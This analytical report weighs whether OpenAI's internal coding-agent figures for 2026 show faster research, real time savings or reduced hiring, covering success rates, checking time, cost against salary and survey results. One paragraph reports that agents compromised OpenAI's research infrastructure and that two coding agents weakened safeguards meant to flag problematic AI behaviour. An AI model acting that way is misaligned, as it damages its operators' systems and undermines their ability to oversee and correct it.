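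Researchers may also have learned to write better instructions, which affect whether an agent succeeds. The results also depend on an AI classifier to decide what counts as success, and the September analysis left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If an agent writes code that nobody ever runs, the classifier may have no result to judge, and abandoned work like this is probably worse than average. Leaving it out would make agents look more successful than they were.

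### The time people spend checking

A researcher has to explain a task to an agent and then check the result, which takes time even when the agent succeeds. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand, or 300 hours in total. Explaining and checking take 45 minutes per task, and the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Explaining and checking | Redoing failures | Total human time | Time saved |
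|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 75 hours | 231 hours | 306 hours | −2% |
| 25% | 75 hours | 225 hours | 300 hours | 0% |
| 46% | 75 hours | 162 hours | 237 hours | 21% |
| 79% | 75 hours | 63 hours | 138 hours | 54% |

Under these assumptions, raising the success rate from 23% to 46% turns a slight waste of time into a saving of about a fifth. That would be an important change, but much smaller than 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher might suggest. The example is also somewhat pessimistic, because OpenAI's success rates count only tasks that agents finished without help. Some of the other tasks needed just a short correction, which is quicker than starting again.

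OpenAI's product teams had already found that people can supervise only a few agents at once. Many researchers may have been near that limit by the autumn, since more than two-thirds had at least four agents running at their average daily peak, according to The Rundown AI.

Johnston and colleagues cite research by Demirer and others, which found that large gains on individual tasks may only partly increase final output, because the human steps that follow become bottlenecks. They compare this to the electrification of factories. Many owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged their factories around smaller motors, which took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, OpenAI's early results may understate the eventual savings. The company could reorganise much faster than a factory owner, since it doesn't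 have to rebuild anything.

OpenAI's agents also did damage that staff had to deal with. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with more restrictions. Teams had to rearrange their work, and OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In October, it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, as EconoTimes reported. The time staff spend on such problems isn't included in measures of agent use, but it reduces the labour agents save.

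### Comparing agents with a salary

The median researcher's $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. This figure doesn't show that agents have replaced a well-paid employee.

The $600,000 is what an outside customer would pay for the same usage, while OpenAI pays for the chips, electricity and buildings. If those cost a third of the list price, the median researcher's agents cost the company about $200,000 a year. The true cost is higher when OpenAI is short of computing power, because every token its researchers use is then one it can't sell, and the lost sale may be worth close to the list price.

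Projecting a yearly total from one month's usage is also risky. The mid-August figure of $600 a day gives $150,000 a year, a quarter of the October result. If the $2,400 is an average that includes weekends, the yearly total would be $876,000. If OpenAI halved its prices, the same amount of agent work would be valued at $300,000.

OpenAI also spends this money on top of the researcher's pay. Suppose a researcher costs $2 million a year in salary and share awards, a guess based on the company's 2025 averages. Agents worth $600,000 raise that cost by 30%, so they pay for themselves if the researcher gets at least 30% more done. If their true cost is $200,000, a 10% gain is enough. OpenAI could therefore sensibly spend a great deal on agents without cutting any jobs. If each researcher became 50% more productive for 30% more money, hiring another would be a better deal than before.

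Agents would replace a salary if a researcher left and the team got as much done without filling the post. Usage figures can't show whether that happened, or even whether the heaviest users get the most done. Usage at the 90th percentile is $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year. Some researchers at that level may be achieving extraordinary things, and others may be leaving agents running on unpromising experiments. Researchers have no usage limits, so they have little reason to economise.

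A section of the November report compared agent use with labour costs and rightly classed both as inputs. A company that spends more on agents and the same on salaries has increased its inputs, but it still has to find out what the extra spending produced.

### Why more code and more experiments may not mean more progress

In the November report, OpenAI listed lines of code changed and research experiments as outputs. These come closer to measuring results than running time does, but they still mostly measure activity. OpenAI had acknowledged in September that the amount of code was easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes the same objection to a figure from Anthropic, which reported that its Mythos model had increased the lines of code merged by its staff eightfold.

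Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so the share of code AI writes can overstate how much of the job it does. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). If engineers used to spend a third of their time writing code, and AI took over 80% of that with no need for checking, it would free about 27% of their time. That is far less than 80%, but it would still be worth a lot across an engineering staff of thousands.

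Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how many hours a person would have needed for each of about 7,500 Codex pull requests, and used the middle estimate. This measure should be less sensitive to verbose code than a count of lines. But those hours are only an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers would never have done some of that work by hand.

The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026. Codex use also rose, but OpenAI noted that it had much more computing power than in 2025. Doubling the available chips could let researchers run twice as many experiments without any help from agents. Researchers may also run more experiments because agents make them easy to set up, including some they would once have rejected as unlikely to work, so the increase in experiments may overstate the increase in what researchers learn.

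For OpenAI's research organisation, the result that matters is better models. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The study had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the study is still better evidence of results than a token count. The November report also included among its outputs an index called "OpenAI ECI", apparently a version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. A faster rise in such an index would be a real result, but it could come from more chips or researchers as well as from agents.

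OpenAI concedes much of this. It wrote in September that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as its activity figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. It still thought the figures fitted a widespread impression among its staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". People still set the priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to release a model. OpenAI repeated the point in November, writing that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

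That is a reasonable defence of the figures as evidence that research sped up, and the unneeded office hours and higher success rates both support it. It is a weaker defence of the idea that OpenAI needed fewer people, which OpenAI didn't use the figures to argue.

### Agent use and hiring

The June paper comes closest to discussing hiring in general. Johnston and colleagues write that the spread of agents "could affect team composition, hiring needs, career ladders" and how work is shared between people with different skills. They don't estimate the size of the effect or report that it had begun at OpenAI. The September report doesn't discuss hiring, possibly because OpenAI wrote it, like the November report, to inform the public about AI that speeds up the development of better AI.

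The closest thing to a measure of how many people agents are worth comes from a survey of 101 people in the November report. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power instead. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without them, so each person gets about 67% more done.

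The answer shows that researchers value their agents highly, but it is poor evidence about hiring, partly because nobody actually had to dismiss four colleagues. A team that has organised its work around agents would also need time to adjust without them, so losing them suddenly would be more disruptive than never having had them. And three months is too short for some of the problems of a smaller team to appear, such as having nobody who understands an old system when it fails.

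Anthropic has published more direct evidence on whether AI could replace researchers. According to METR, Anthropic asked 18 people whether its Mythos Preview model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it, and four thought it could. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It weighted tasks by how long they would take people, but relied partly on Claude's own ratings. Neither result shows that Anthropic hired fewer researchers.

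To connect agent use with hiring, OpenAI would have to compare teams. If teams that adopted agents early in 2026 then asked for fewer new employees than similar teams that adopted them later, that would be fairly good evidence of a link. The legal and recruiting departments might be useful to study because they moved to Codex within a few weeks in April, so a change in hiring plans soon afterwards would stand out. OpenAI has the records to do this, since Johnston and colleagues already matched its usage data to job functions.

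The only hiring reported in the November findings was in safety and alignment, the research area where effort grew most. OpenAI added people there while also using agents heavily.
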